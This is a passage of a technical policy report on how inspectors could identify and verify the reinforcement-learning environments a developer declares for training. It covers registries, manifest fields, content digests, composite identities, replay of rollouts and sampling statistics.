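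None of these checks would catch a misleading description. A fifty-turn shell task labeled "single-turn" on the Environments Hub will pass if the code loads and the rollouts finish. If the environment is public, users would notice the wrong label and complain, but a private one has no public users to report the error.

### Harbor and OpenReward list individual tasks

A registry entry for a whole environment may not show when its tasks change. Harbor reduces this problem by making the task its basic unit, according to its announcement of self-service publishing for the registry. Each Harbor task has one instruction, a container and a test script. A dataset is a collection of tasks, and its manifest, `dataset.toml`, lists each task's name and a digest of its files. An inspector can compare two versions of the manifest to see which tasks were added, removed or altered.

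Harbor also supports custom registries, which can be a single JSON file. Each entry lists a dataset, its version and its tasks, and can include the code repository and exact revision that contain each task. If a developer used the same format for an internal list, Harbor could find and run the tasks automatically.

Under the Open Reward Standard, the environment itself supplies the list. According to AI Engineer, which profiles companies in the field, the standard comes from the company General Reasoning and adds rewards, endings and task definitions to the usual way models call tools. Tasks also have reproducible splits, which are fixed divisions such as one set for training and another for testing. A program can request an environment's tools or all the tasks in a split, according to the documentation of the OpenReward software package.

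General Reasoning runs a public catalogue called OpenReward, but an environment doesn't have to be listed there. Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* says the same environment can run on the OpenReward platform, on a developer's own servers or on a single computer. An inspector would therefore need access to the servers used for training, and could then request the task list directly.

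### How large the registries are

The published sizes come from different dates and count different things.

| Registry | Published size | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium | none; it depends on the program | | environments that a program has registered |
| MCP Registry | 9,652 | 24 May 2026 | tool servers |
| Environments Hub | over 400 | October 2025 | crowdsourced environments and evaluations |
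| OpenEnv hub | over 4,000 | about June 2026 | environments |
| NeMo Gym | over 100 | current documentation | environments |
| OpenReward | over 330 | 2026 | environments |
| Harbor | 28 | undated | datasets, with 6,375 tasks between them |

The news site gentic.news reported the MCP Registry figure, which is well below the total number of public tool servers. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* lists over 21,000 servers in the directory MCP.so and over 23,000 in its rival Glama, and notes that neither count includes companies' internal servers.

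The Environments Hub count dates from October 2025 and is probably far too low by now. It comes from Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), which covered the environments the company had gathered in two months through bounties and a residency programme, and announced grants to raise the total into the thousands. The OpenEnv figure comes from zkwentz and colleagues, the NeMo Gym figure from NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, and the Harbor figures from Harbor's *Registry*, which is undated.

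The counts in the table can't be added into a meaningful total, because entries differ in size and some environments appear in more than one registry. One entry in OpenEnv's catalogue, Agent World Model, contains 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks, while NeMo Gym has a single entry for an office assistant with 27 tools and 690 tasks. Another NeMo Gym entry is a Python environment from OpenEnv.

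The same name can also refer to datasets of very different sizes. Harbor lists a dataset called `swesmith` with 100 tasks, whereas the SWE-smith collection that Song and colleagues used has 14,103. An inspector who found "SWE-smith" in a declaration would have to ask which one the developer meant.

### The manifests, field by field

The next table compares the fields that each project documents. "No" means the format has no standard field for the information, although a builder might mention it in a description or a README (the text file that introduces a software package).

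| Information | Gymnasium's `EnvSpec` | MCP's `server.json` | Environments Hub's `pyproject.toml` | OpenEnv's `openenv.yaml` | NeMo Gym's `manifest.yaml` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Version | optional | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Description | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Location of the code | import path | package or web address | the package itself | container image and class names | names of the servers that run it |
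| Tools | no | general capabilities | optional `tools` tag | name of the action class | no |
| Step or turn limit | optional | no | no | no | no |
| Datasets | no | no | no | no | each file, with its type |
| Training or testing | no | no | optional tag | no | type of each dataset |
| State kept in a session | no | no | no | no | optional |
| Sandbox | no | no | no | container image | optional |
| Reward | threshold, optional | no | no | no | range, and whether higher is better |
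| Randomness | yes or no | no | no | no | seeded, stochastic or unknown |
| Source of an adopted environment | no | no | no | no | optional |
| Licence | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Model trained, dates, rollouts | no | no | no | no | no |

Manifest files don't always follow the documentation. The example `openenv.yaml` in OpenEnv's documentation has an environment version, a container image, and the names of the classes that define actions and observations. A real file on the hub, *api-debug-env / openenv.yaml* by the user yadnyeshkolte, has none of these. It gives a port number and other server settings, then lists three debugging tasks with limits of 15, 25 and 40 steps. Both files give the format version as 1. An inspector would find the step limits more useful than most of the documented fields, but software written for the documented format wouldn't read them.

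OpenEnv's manifest is unlikely to gain a field for rewards soon. Hugging Face wrote in June 2026 that the project would focus on how environments are published and run, and would leave other libraries to define rewards. It also plans to let builders define rewards outside OpenEnv.

NeMo Gym has by far the most detailed manifest. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.environment.manifest* calls it a "typed contract", meaning that software checks each field and rejects a file that breaks the rules. Each environment's manifest must give the reward range and list at least one dataset, and each dataset must have the type `train`, `validation`, `benchmark` or `example`. For an environment copied from elsewhere, the manifest can also record the original source, the revision, and the date when somebody last reconciled the copy with the source.

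Two of the fields help show whether training was agentic. `state` can be `none` or `per_session`, so it can distinguish a quiz that keeps nothing from a shell whose files persist between commands. `integration_profile` has four possible values, including `custom-gym-verifier` and `external-agent-loop`. The name `external-agent-loop` suggests that the model acts in a loop outside NeMo Gym, in which case the harness needs its own entry. Neither field is conclusive, since a model can make several tool calls without changing any state.

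The contract also has gaps that would matter to an inspector. A builder can omit `state` and `sandbox` unless another field requires them, and the randomness field defaults to "unknown". There is no field for tools or a turn limit. However, the format accepts "internal" and "proprietary" as licences, so a company can write a valid manifest for an environment it never intends to publish.

The manifest describes an environment but doesn't record how a developer used it, so a developer that had trained a model on the environment for a month could hold the same manifest as one that had never opened it. A `train` label means that the builder prepared the data for training, but a developer can also train on a dataset labelled `benchmark`. The `model_server` field names the software component that serves a model, not the model itself, and NVIDIA's own validation code leaves the model to be filled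 in when the job runs.

### A declaration entry for the shell task

Suppose that a developer used NeMo Gym to train a model on the shell task, in which the model must repair a web server in up to fifty commands. The task has grown into an imaginary environment called `web-server-repair`, with 400 different faults. A complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
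| Name | `web-server-repair` | manifest |
| Version | `1.2.0` | manifest |
| Description | Repair a Linux machine whose web server won't start | manifest |
| Kind | environment, not benchmark | manifest |
| Adopted from | a public code repository; reconciled on 2 October 2026 | manifest |
| Datasets | `faults.jsonl` (train); `held_out.jsonl` (validation) | manifest |
| State | `per_session` | manifest |
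| Sandbox | Linux container | manifest |
| Reward range | 0 to 1, higher is better | manifest |
| Integration profile | `external-agent-loop` | manifest |
| Model trained | Model B, from checkpoint 12 to checkpoint 15 | added |
| Purpose | reinforcement learning | added |
| Dates | 3 to 9 November 2026 | added |
| Tasks used | all 400 in `faults.jsonl`; none in `held_out.jsonl` | added |
| Rollouts | 19,200 generated, of which 11,450 contributed to an update | added |
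| Harness | in-house harness, version 4.1 | added |
| Tools enabled | `open_shell` and `run_command` | added |
| Turn limit | 50 | added |
| Network access | a copy of the Linux package archive; nothing else | added |
| Changes to the reward | the trainer subtracts 0.01 for each command | added |

The manifest supplies ten of the twenty fields, but they're the easier half. An inspector with only those ten would know that the environment exists and could probably guess that it trains agents. The other ten connect the environment to a particular model and record the training conditions.

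Some of the added fields prevent misreadings of the manifest. The manifest lists a reward range of 0 to 1, but the model learned from rewards as low as −0.5 because an attempt that fails after fifty commands loses half a point. The entry counts both the rollouts generated and the rollouts used, because a trainer may discard many attempts. Here, the developer ran 16 attempts at each of 400 tasks, three times over, for a total of 19,200, and used about 60% of them. If the entry gave only the number used, it wouldn't match the records of the machines that ran all the attempts.

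The tools need their own field because the developer can change them without changing the tasks, as with tasksets in verifiers. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* presents the same separation as an advantage of Harbor.

Network access can also be set outside an environment's manifest. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, documents how to use them with NeMo Gym. The developer adds a configuration file for the sandbox provider when starting a run, and E2B's example includes the line `allow_internet_access: true`. Changing "true" to "false" would cut the model off from the internet without changing the manifest. An inspector should therefore ask for the run's sandbox settings rather than rely on the environment's description.

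Most of the missing information is already in the files that start a training run, since the software couldn't run without it. For example, a configuration file for Prime Intellect's hosted training service names an environment, `primeintellect/math-python`, and allows ten turns. A developer could fill in the model, harness, tools and limits from such files automatically. The dates and the number of rollouts would have to come from logs, because a configuration file only shows what the developer planned to run.

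Harbor shows that software can collect this kind of record with little effort. By default, it sends its makers anonymous statistics at the end of each job, including the model and agent names, the number of attempts planned and completed, the average reward, and the type of network access. The statistics include the names of public datasets from Harbor's registry but not the names of private tasks, and a user can turn off the reporting with one setting. These statistics wouldn't serve as a declaration, but a regulator could reasonably ask for a similar report that includes the private names.

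### From a public listing to a training record

A public listing shows that somebody made an environment available. To list what a developer trained on, an inspector would also need to know that the developer obtained the environment and used it for training, and which model it trained. The hubs provide almost none of this information. The Environments Hub gives builders statistics on how many people use an environment, but these counts don't identify developers, and a company that has downloaded the package once can use it as often as it likes on its own machines.

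A developer who downloads an environment may only have tested finished models with it, so a download isn't evidence of training. Prime Intellect describes training environments and tests of agents as "basically the same thing" and distributes both in the same packages. The hub's `train` tag isn't evidence of training either, because it means "suitable for RL training" and the builder adds it before anybody has used the environment.

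The listing also omits environments that a developer keeps private, which may well be most of what the largest developers use. Almost everything on a hub will be irrelevant to any one developer, so an inspector who started with OpenEnv's 4,000 environments would have to rule out thousands and still couldn't learn about internal ones.

The gap is narrowest where one company runs both the registry and the training. *Introducing Lab* (Prime Intellect, 2026) announced a platform that combines the Environments Hub with hosted training, so the company's systems must handle both the environment's name and the training run. With suitable records, Prime Intellect could confirm a customer's declaration, including entries for private environments on the hub. This wouldn't work for a developer with its own data centres, because it doesn't need to share any information with a hub.

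The list has to come from the developer's own training configurations and logs, but public registries are still useful to an inspector for reference. If a declaration names a public environment, the inspector can download the package, read the code and compare it with the developer's description without asking the developer for anything. For private environments, the developer would have to provide the package as well as the entry, though it could use the same manifest format for both.

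## Fixing which version was used

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on `web-server-repair`, version 1.2.0, and gives the inspector a copy. The inspector still has to check whether the copy matches the files used in training several months earlier. The version number can't establish that, because someone sets it by hand and could have changed the files without changing the number.

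### Labels and digests

A *version label*, such as 1.2.0, is a name that somebody chooses, while a *digest* is calculated from a file's contents. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same file gets the same digest, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. An inspector who has a file's digest from the time of training can therefore check in seconds whether a copy is identical to that file.

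But a digest doesn't show which of two versions is newer, or whether they differ by a new tool or a corrected spelling mistake. People need version labels for that, so a declaration should contain both the label and the digest.

Environment names in Gymnasium end in a version number such as `-v0`. By convention, the maintainers raise the number when a change could affect results. For instance, `CartPole-v0` and `CartPole-v1` run the same code, but an episode stops after 200 steps in the first and 500 in the second. The version number is useful to an inspector as long as everyone follows the convention. Gymnasium doesn't check the number against the code, so a developer can rewrite an in-house environment without changing its version number.

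On the Environments Hub, the label is the version number of a Python package, which the builder writes in the package's manifest. The installation command may omit this number, as in the basic form given in Verifiers, `prime env install user/environment-name`. For environments in the Verifiers code repository, the installer takes the "main" branch unless the user names another branch or a commit (one saved state of the code), so two developers who used the default a month apart could have different code. A commit is safer to cite than a branch because Git, the usual system for tracking code, computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history.

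The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry has stricter rules. Each time somebody publishes a server, they must give it a new version string, and nobody can change the string or the rest of the entry afterwards. The string can have almost any format, but the registry rejects anything that looks like a range of versions. Builders may publish a new version just to correct the description, so a new version string doesn't always mean new software. The registry is still a preview, and its maintainers warn that they may reset the data, so an inspector shouldn't count on it to keep old entries.

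Even an entry that nobody can edit may point to something that changes. Zscaler's *Official MCP Registry* lists the security company's container as `docker.io/zscaler/zscaler-mcp-server:latest`, where `latest` is a tag that can later point to a different image.

### Container tags and container digests

Container registries follow a standard from the Open Container Initiative (OCI). *What package registries could borrow from OCI* (2026) explains how they store containers. A builder uploads each piece of a container, then a manifest that lists the pieces by digest and size. To download the container, a program fetches the manifest, reads the digests and requests those pieces. If somebody alters one byte of a piece, that piece's digest changes, so the manifest and its own digest must change too.

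A tag is a readable name that points to a manifest. The owner can normally point `latest`, or even `1.2.0`, to a different manifest at any time. A reference that contains the manifest's digest always identifies the same container, but the owner may delete that container. A developer who declares a digest should therefore also have to keep the files.

According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, builders can identify a container by tag or by digest in its MCP Registry entry. One other format, a bundle attached to a code release, requires a SHA-256 digest in its entry. The registry doesn't check this digest, but the program that installs the bundle does.

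NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents in sandboxes, already lets users replace the base container only with an official one named by digest or one that the program has just built and pinned itself. A regulator could set a similar requirement for training environments using existing methods.

### The identity tests in RFC 008

RFC 008 (short for "request for comments"), issue 778 in OpenEnv's GitHub repository, is a proposal by zkwentz and colleagues to validate everything on the project's hub. Most of its eleven tests are about speed and quality, but several would help identify an environment.

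The most useful requirement is that two builds from the same source code produce the same digest. Ordinary builds often fail this, for example because they save the time of day in a file or download a library that has changed since the last build. An inspector who has read the source code then can't tell whether the developer's container came from it. If the build is reproducible, the inspector can build a second container and compare digests.

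Another test requires that changing one application file alters only the top one or two layers of the container. Each layer has its own digest, so an inspector comparing two versions could see at once that the operating system was the same and examine only the rest.

RFC 008 also requires a signature that cosign, a tool for signing containers, can verify. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular digest. That would make it hard for a developer to disown a container later, but it wouldn't stop a developer from signing a misleading environment.

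The same test requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages inside the container. The test checks only that the list is attached and machine-readable, so a list missing half the packages would pass. Under the OCI standard, signatures and SBOMs are separate items that refer to the container by its digest. An outside auditor could therefore add a signature after training without changing that digest.

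OpenEnv doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. In late August 2026, its index of RFCs still ended at 005. In early September, the documentation for `openenv validate` listed checks for required files, Docker support and whether a running server follows the interface, but none for digests or signatures.

### What can change while the package stays the same

Even if OpenEnv adopted every test in RFC 008, a package's digest would cover only the files inside it, and much of what a model encounters in training may come from outside the package.

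Start-up settings are the simplest case. In the verifiers library, a developer can pass any arguments the builder supports when loading an installed package. OpenEnv's *Releases* records that version 0.3.0 let builders set variables and passwords when they deploy an environment. The same release fixed a fault in an environment for running Python, which could keep an outdated choice of language model after a reset. A log of the requested settings could therefore have listed the wrong model, so the record should contain the values that were in force.

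A developer can also load local files in place of the published ones under the same name. OpenEnv's example loads `openenv/echo_env` from its public container, then loads it again from a folder on the user's computer. The training script uses the same name both times, but the second load uses whatever code is in the folder.

The tasks may be in a separate dataset. In Prime Intellect's *BYO Harness*, a sample row of data holds a prompt, an answer and the entry `"max_turns": 1`. Changing that 1 to 50 would turn a single-reply task into a long one without any change to the code. Changes in wording matter too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), by the project's maintainers, cites a calendar environment built by the company Turing. Models succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks gave explicit calendar identifiers, and about 40% when the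 same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

An OpenEnv proposal, *[RFC 007] add Environment dataset (taskset) RFC* (burtenshaw, 2026), would give a set of tasks a standard address ending in `@` and a revision. A file stored with the tasks would name the software that runs them, as a hosted application, a container or a package. An inspector could then get the data and the environment from one reference. The revision would need to be a commit, because a branch name can later point to a different version.

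The proposal is titled RFC 007, but its file uses the number RFC 006, as did Hugging Face when it announced the plan in June 2026. Hugging Face used 007 for a plan to let developers define rewards in other libraries. A week later, burtenshaw (2026) submitted *[RFC 006] add external environment import rfc*, on a third subject. An automated review of it by Claude Code found two other open proposals numbered 006 and a roadmap that had already reserved the number for something else. People chose these RFC numbers by hand, but GitHub assigned the submission numbers, 727 and 794, so those are unambiguous.

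External rewards would weaken the package digest further. The digest covers the reward as long as OpenEnv keeps it inside the environment, but it wouldn't cover a reward defined in another library. Rewards can also change during a run. A first draft of RFC 004 from December 2025, which OpenEnv later redesigned, would have let a trainer adjust reward settings by web request, so that builders could reward different things early and late in training. A digest taken at the start of such a run would cover only the initial reward.

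The version of a remote service is harder to pin down. A package may contain only the address of a tool server, and the server's operator can add a tool without changing the digest of any file on the developer's machine. Model Context Protocol advises operators to match a remote server's version label to the version of the service, but the label can't prove that they did.

The grader may also be remote. OpenEnv's `LLMJudge` sends a written prompt to a language model and uses the answer as a score. The company that hosts that model can replace it, and then the same work earns a different reward. The grader can also go offline. The OpenEnv maintainer Sergio Paniego found that failed scorers in a watercolour-painting project had been returning zero, as if the model being trained had painted badly. He changed the code to return no score and leave those attempts out. Before that fix, a scorer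 outage could have affected training in a way that no file in the package described.

### One package, two kinds of training

An invented package called `log-totals` shows how much a setting can do. Each task gives the sizes of some log files and asks for the sum, for example 41,210 + 8,774 + 19,016 bytes. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right (69,000 here) and 0 otherwise. The package loads through one function:

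```python
def load_environment(tool="calculator", max_turns=1):
    ...
```

With these defaults, the model writes one expression, the calculator evaluates it, and the task ends. In a second run, the developer loads the same package with `tool="shell"` and `max_turns=50`. The model can now run up to fifty commands on a Linux machine, reading each output before choosing the next command. It could write scripts, search the disk or look for the file with the answers. A rule against agentic training would probably allow the first run and forbid the second.

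The developer pins the package by digest in both runs, and the two digests are identical because the package contained both branches of the code each time. An inspector who compared the digests would correctly conclude that the software was the same.

To tell the runs apart, the developer can give each one a *composite identity*. The developer takes a digest of each part that affects the model's interaction with the environment, lists the digests in a file in a fixed order, and takes the digest of that file. The digests below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

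| Part | What the digest covers | Calculator run | Shell run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: package | every file in `log-totals` | `7c1e09ab` | `7c1e09ab` |
| Code: harness | the program that runs the model | `b83f5520` | `b83f5520` |
| Container | the container's manifest | `e4420d6f` | `e4420d6f` |
| Data | the file of tasks | `19b8c3f2` | `19b8c3f2` |
| Reward | the scoring code and any changes in the trainer | `a05d7713` | `a05d7713` |
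| Settings | tool, turn limit, network access | `52f0be48` | `c96a1e07` |
| **Composite** | the six digests above | `3d8817ca` | `f1b2604e` |

Only the settings differ, and that is enough to change the composite. The inspector needs the individual digests as well, because the composite alone would show that something had changed but not what. For the settings, the inspector should also get the file itself, which is short and readable:

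| Run | Settings file |
|---|---|
| Calculator | `{"max_turns":1,"network":false,"tool":"calculator"}` |
| Shell | `{"max_turns":50,"network":false,"tool":"shell"}` |

The settings must appear in a consistent order and with consistent spacing, or two files with the same settings will have different digests. They must include defaults, so that a reader doesn't have to search the code for them. The developer should leave passwords out of the file but record which account each one belongs to, since a tool server may offer different tools to different accounts.

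The harness needs its own line because developers can change it without changing the tasks. Small pieces of connecting code belong on this line too. *openenv env*, which documents the link between verifiers and OpenEnv, requires a function that converts each observation into the messages the model reads. If that function dropped error messages, the model would train under different conditions even though the container was unchanged.

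The environment's identity should leave out some details of the training run. *Verifiers* assigns the choice of model, the sampling settings and the number of rollouts to the trainer. The declaration should include these, but if they were part of the composite, the same environment would get a new identity every time a developer trained another model on it.

A developer could store all this with existing tools. An OCI manifest lists digests and has a digest of its own, and the standard allows items other than containers. If the six parts were stored as the pieces of one OCI item, the digest of its manifest would serve as the composite, and a signature could refer to it.

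Remote services have no file to fingerprint, so their lines in the identity can hold only the best available substitute. For a tool server, this is a saved copy of the tool list the trainer received. For a grader with downloadable weights, it is the digest of the weights. For a grader hosted by another company, the developer can record the exact model name, the grading prompt and the dates, and keep the scores it returned. None of these would reveal an unannounced change to a service that kept the same name, so a regulator might reasonably require developers to host their own copies of graders and tool servers for training above a certain size.

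### Which changes need a fresh declaration

Environments change often, and requiring a new declaration for every new digest would give the inspector too many to review. OpenEnv released version 0.2.1 on 31 January 2026 and had reached 0.9.0 by 22 October. Version 0.3.1 updated `idna`, a small library for international web addresses, in environments for financial questions, text games and the Julia programming language. Each of those updates gives the container a new digest but almost certainly doesn't change what the model learns.

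However, the developer's description of a change is a poor guide. The notes for version 0.3.0 list a fix to how the Terminal-Bench 2 environment evaluates rewards alongside repairs to web pages and a driving simulator. A model trained after that fix may have earned rewards for different behaviour. A workable rule would instead depend on which part of the composite changed and what the change did.

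| What changed | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A new tool or wider network access; a different harness; a turn limit that rises from 1; files that now persist between actions; a reward for something not rewarded before; a new kind of task | Files a fresh declaration before training on the new version |
| More tasks of a declared kind; reworded prompts; a turn limit that rises from 50 to 60; new weights for existing rewards; a newer version of the same grader | Lists the new identity in a monthly update |
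| Library updates, corrected comments and moved files, if a replay gives the same results | Records the new identity in a log and files nothing |

Under this rule, switching `log-totals` from a calculator to a shell would require a new declaration for two reasons, the different tool and the different turn limit, even though no code changed. The `idna` updates would go in the log.

For the replay, the developer takes the actions from a few hundred saved rollouts, sends them to the old and new versions with the same seeds, and compares the observations and rewards. If the results differ, the change goes in the monthly update at least. A replay can't detect a new tool, because none of the old actions call it, so the developer has to compare the tool lists and settings first. Environments that depend on live websites or a hosted grader will often fail the replay even when the developer hasn't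 changed them. Changes to these environments would therefore go in the monthly update by default, which only requires the developer to add a line to a file.

Each new version should be compared with the last one that was fully declared, rather than the one just before it. Otherwise a developer could raise the turn limit from 50 to 60, then to 70, and eventually reach 500 without ever making a change that looked important. The table would need a threshold for accumulated changes, such as requiring a new declaration once the turn limit has doubled.

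Some changes happen mid-run, when stopping thousands of chips to wait for paperwork would be expensive. If the developer plans the changes, it can declare them once by putting the whole schedule in the settings file, for example ten turns for the first thousand updates and fifty after that. For unplanned changes in the lower two rows of the table, training can continue, but the log should give the first and last checkpoint for each identity. An inspector could then see that a model was trained in version `3d8817ca` up to checkpoint 12 and in another version after that, even if both were labelled 1.2.0.

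## Checking declared environments against the training run

An entry can name exact files and settings and still be false, because the developer may have trained the model on something else. An inspector can test an entry with five checks.

| Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Run conformance tests | The environment loads and follows its interface |
| 2. Record digests before the run | The files existed by a certain date and haven't changed since |
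| 3. Compare the entry with configurations and logs | The developer's own records agree with each other |
| 4. Replay sampled rollouts | The declared environment gives the logged observations and rewards |
| 5. Re-execute sampled weight updates | The logged rollouts produce the change in the model |

In the imaginary entry for `web-server-repair`, the developer declares that Model B trained on this environment between checkpoints 12 and 15, in 19,200 rollouts, with two tools, a limit of fifty commands and a penalty of 0.01 for each command.

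### Conformance tests

OpenEnv's command `openenv validate` can check a folder of files or a running server. For a folder, according to Hugging Face's *CLI*, it checks that there is a lock file (which fixes the library versions), that the package defines a command for starting the server, and that the server's main file has a `main()` function. For a running server, it compares the server's behaviour with a numbered version of the interface and reports a result for each criterion. The Environments Hub's automatic tests also have a model attempt a few tasks.

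Passing the tests shows only that the environment has the right format. If the developer changed the test script in `web-server-repair` to give every attempt a reward of 1, the environment would still start, accept commands and return a number, so it would pass both sets of tests. The tests are still worth running first, because an inspector can't replay anything in an environment that doesn't start.

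*NetForge RL* (2026) describes a stricter test, used in a simulator for training cyber-defence agents. The test replays a reference episode from a fixed seed and compares a fingerprint of the result with a stored one. If a developer supplied a reference episode with each entry, an inspector could confirm in minutes that a copy of the environment behaved as it did when the developer filed the entry.

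### Digests before the run

Before training starts, the developer sends the inspector the composite identity of each environment, and the inspector records the date. This lets the developer keep the files secret but prevents it from swapping in a tamer version later.

Short files need extra protection because an inspector could compute the digest of every plausible settings file, such as one for each turn limit from 1 to 1,000, and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing its digest.

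The developer should also commit to the rollouts as the run goes on. A *Merkle tree* keeps this commitment small. Software computes a digest of each rollout, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. The developer sends that digest to the inspector. To prove later that a rollout was in a log of 19,200, the developer reveals the rollout and about 15 digests.

Some developers already hash their checkpoints for reasons other than inspection. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world. The training machines broadcast a SHA-256 digest of each new checkpoint so that volunteers could tell whether they had downloaded the right weights. An inspector who kept those digests could later check whether the developer had supplied the same sequence of checkpoints.

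A commitment proves that files existed, but not that the developer used them. The developer could commit to both a calculator version and a shell version of an environment and later reveal only the calculator. The inspector should therefore count the commitments and require the developer to open or explain every one.

### Configurations and logs

A run's configuration may not identify the environment precisely. Prime Intellect's example configuration for its hosted training service gives no version number for the environment, so the trainer should log the digest of the environment it loaded.

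The inspector can then look for contradictions between the logs and the entry. For `web-server-repair`:

- Each of the 400 tasks should appear 48 times (three rounds of 16 attempts).
- No attempt should contain more than fifty commands or call a third tool.
- A repair that succeeded after 12 commands should have a training reward of 0.88.
- Each of the 11,450 rollouts that contributed to an update should appear in a batch that the trainer processed between checkpoints 12 and 15.

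Even counting rollouts needs care, because some training methods run attempts that never become training examples. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent by returning to up to four points in each attempt, trying a different action and letting the agent finish. The difference between the two final rewards determined how much credit the original action received. They kept 24,000 attempts for training and ran up to 96,000 alternatives to score them, so a developer could honestly report either 24,000 rollouts or up to 120,000. The log should include both sets, since an inspector can't recompute the credit without the alternatives.

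This comparison will catch mistakes and careless lies. But a developer determined to cheat could write a false configuration and a false log that matches it, so the inspector needs to check the log against evidence other than the developer's own records.

### Replaying the environment's half of a rollout

An inspector can replay a rollout by sending the recorded actions to the declared environment and checking whether it returns the recorded observations and reward. This doesn't require the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of controlled replay with a live rerun, in which the agent chooses its tool calls again. In a live rerun, a difference could come from either the agent or the environment.

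Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, built replays of this kind to find the step at which coding agents go wrong. They opened a fresh container and repeated the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared its output, return code and set of changed files with the record. They used 26 rules, written beforehand, to ignore harmless differences such as times and temporary file names. They rejected the attempt if any other mismatch remained.

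Of 94 attempts, 70 (74%) replayed exactly. The other 24 had printed values that vary between runs. The agent's attempts averaged about 61 steps, so a 26% failure rate corresponds to roughly one step in 200 with output that varies. Long agentic rollouts are therefore harder to replay exactly than short ones, even when each command is quite reliable.

Rewards varied less than observations. Shen and colleagues graded 46 finished repairs a second time, and each got the same result as before. That makes sense, because a test script usually checks whether the program works, not what the screen showed along the way.

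A simulator can avoid the problem altogether. In *NetForge RL*, all randomness comes from the seed and even the clock in the log files is simulated, so observations and rewards repeat bit for bit. A real operating system running real software has many more sources of variation, but a developer can remove some of them. Before training, Li and colleagues re-ran tasks three times and discarded 166 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 (6.8%) because their results were inconsistent. They also saved a fixed copy of every software package a task might install and recorded websites' replies to play back later. A few tests still varied with the order in which the computer listed its files.

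Developers have their own reasons to make rollouts replayable. In *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026), a technical report on a model for long office and research tasks, the developers keep a rollout for training only if they can rebuild its starting state, isolate its tools and rerun its grader. They do this to separate failures of the model from failures of the infrastructure. For each rollout they save nearly the same records an inspector would ask for: the seed, the versions of the task generator, tools and grader, the actions and observations, the changes to files, and the reason the attempt ended.

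A successful replay shows that the declared environment *could* have produced the log. For an arithmetic quiz, this is weak evidence that it did, since any program can output "37 + 37". The evidence is much stronger for a fifty-command session on a broken web server, because the easiest way to produce fifty consistent outputs is to run the machine.

### How many rollouts to sample

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the logged rollouts doesn't match the declared environment. If the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the probability that every one matches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch, the inspector needs

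n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of logged rollouts that don't match | Random samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 rollouts works about as well for a log of twenty million as for one of twenty thousand. The inspector must draw the sample after the developer has committed to the log, because otherwise the developer could repair the chosen rollouts before committing.

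These figures cover logged rollouts only. If the developer kept an environment out of the log, every sample could match.

Inspectors need to sample small environments separately. If one environment supplied 100 of a million rollouts, a random draw of 299 from the whole log would have a 3% chance of including any of them. An inspector who applied the 1% standard to each of 300 declared environments would have to replay 299 rollouts from each, or 89,700 in total.

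A bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes honest rollouts always match. At the failure rate Shen and colleagues found, 299 honest rollouts would produce about 76 mismatches. If the inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, detecting one extra percentage point of false entries above that background would take roughly 20,600 samples, more than the 19,200 in the whole `web-server-repair` log.

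Comparing rewards instead of every line of output would greatly reduce the background mismatch rate, but 46 agreements in a row are still consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%. Before using the comparison to judge a developer, an inspector should measure this rate for each environment by generating new rollouts in the declared environment, replaying them, and counting how often an honest record fails. Alternatively, the rule could require developers to filter out unstable tasks before training, as Li and colleagues did.

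### Checking which model wrote the actions

A replay takes the model's actions as given, so a rollout could pass even if another model had written it. Having the declared model generate the text again isn't a conclusive test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and that order depends on what else the server is doing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but developers don't run large training jobs that way.

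*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. As the model generates text, software saves the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each set into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A checker then runs the finished text through the declared weights and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. If the rollouts in the example averaged 20,000 tokens, the fingerprints for all 19,200 would take about 3 gigabytes.

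Later methods use less storage or none. Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, which stores a smaller fingerprint, and Token-DiFR, which stores nothing extra but requires the checker to know the random seed the developer used to choose each token. With the same seed, an honest developer and the checker choose the same token more than 98% of the time, and otherwise they choose close alternatives. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail Proof, a fingerprint for reinforcement learning. It uses 4 bytes per token, about half as much as TOPLOC, and is meant to reject rollouts from outdated checkpoints.

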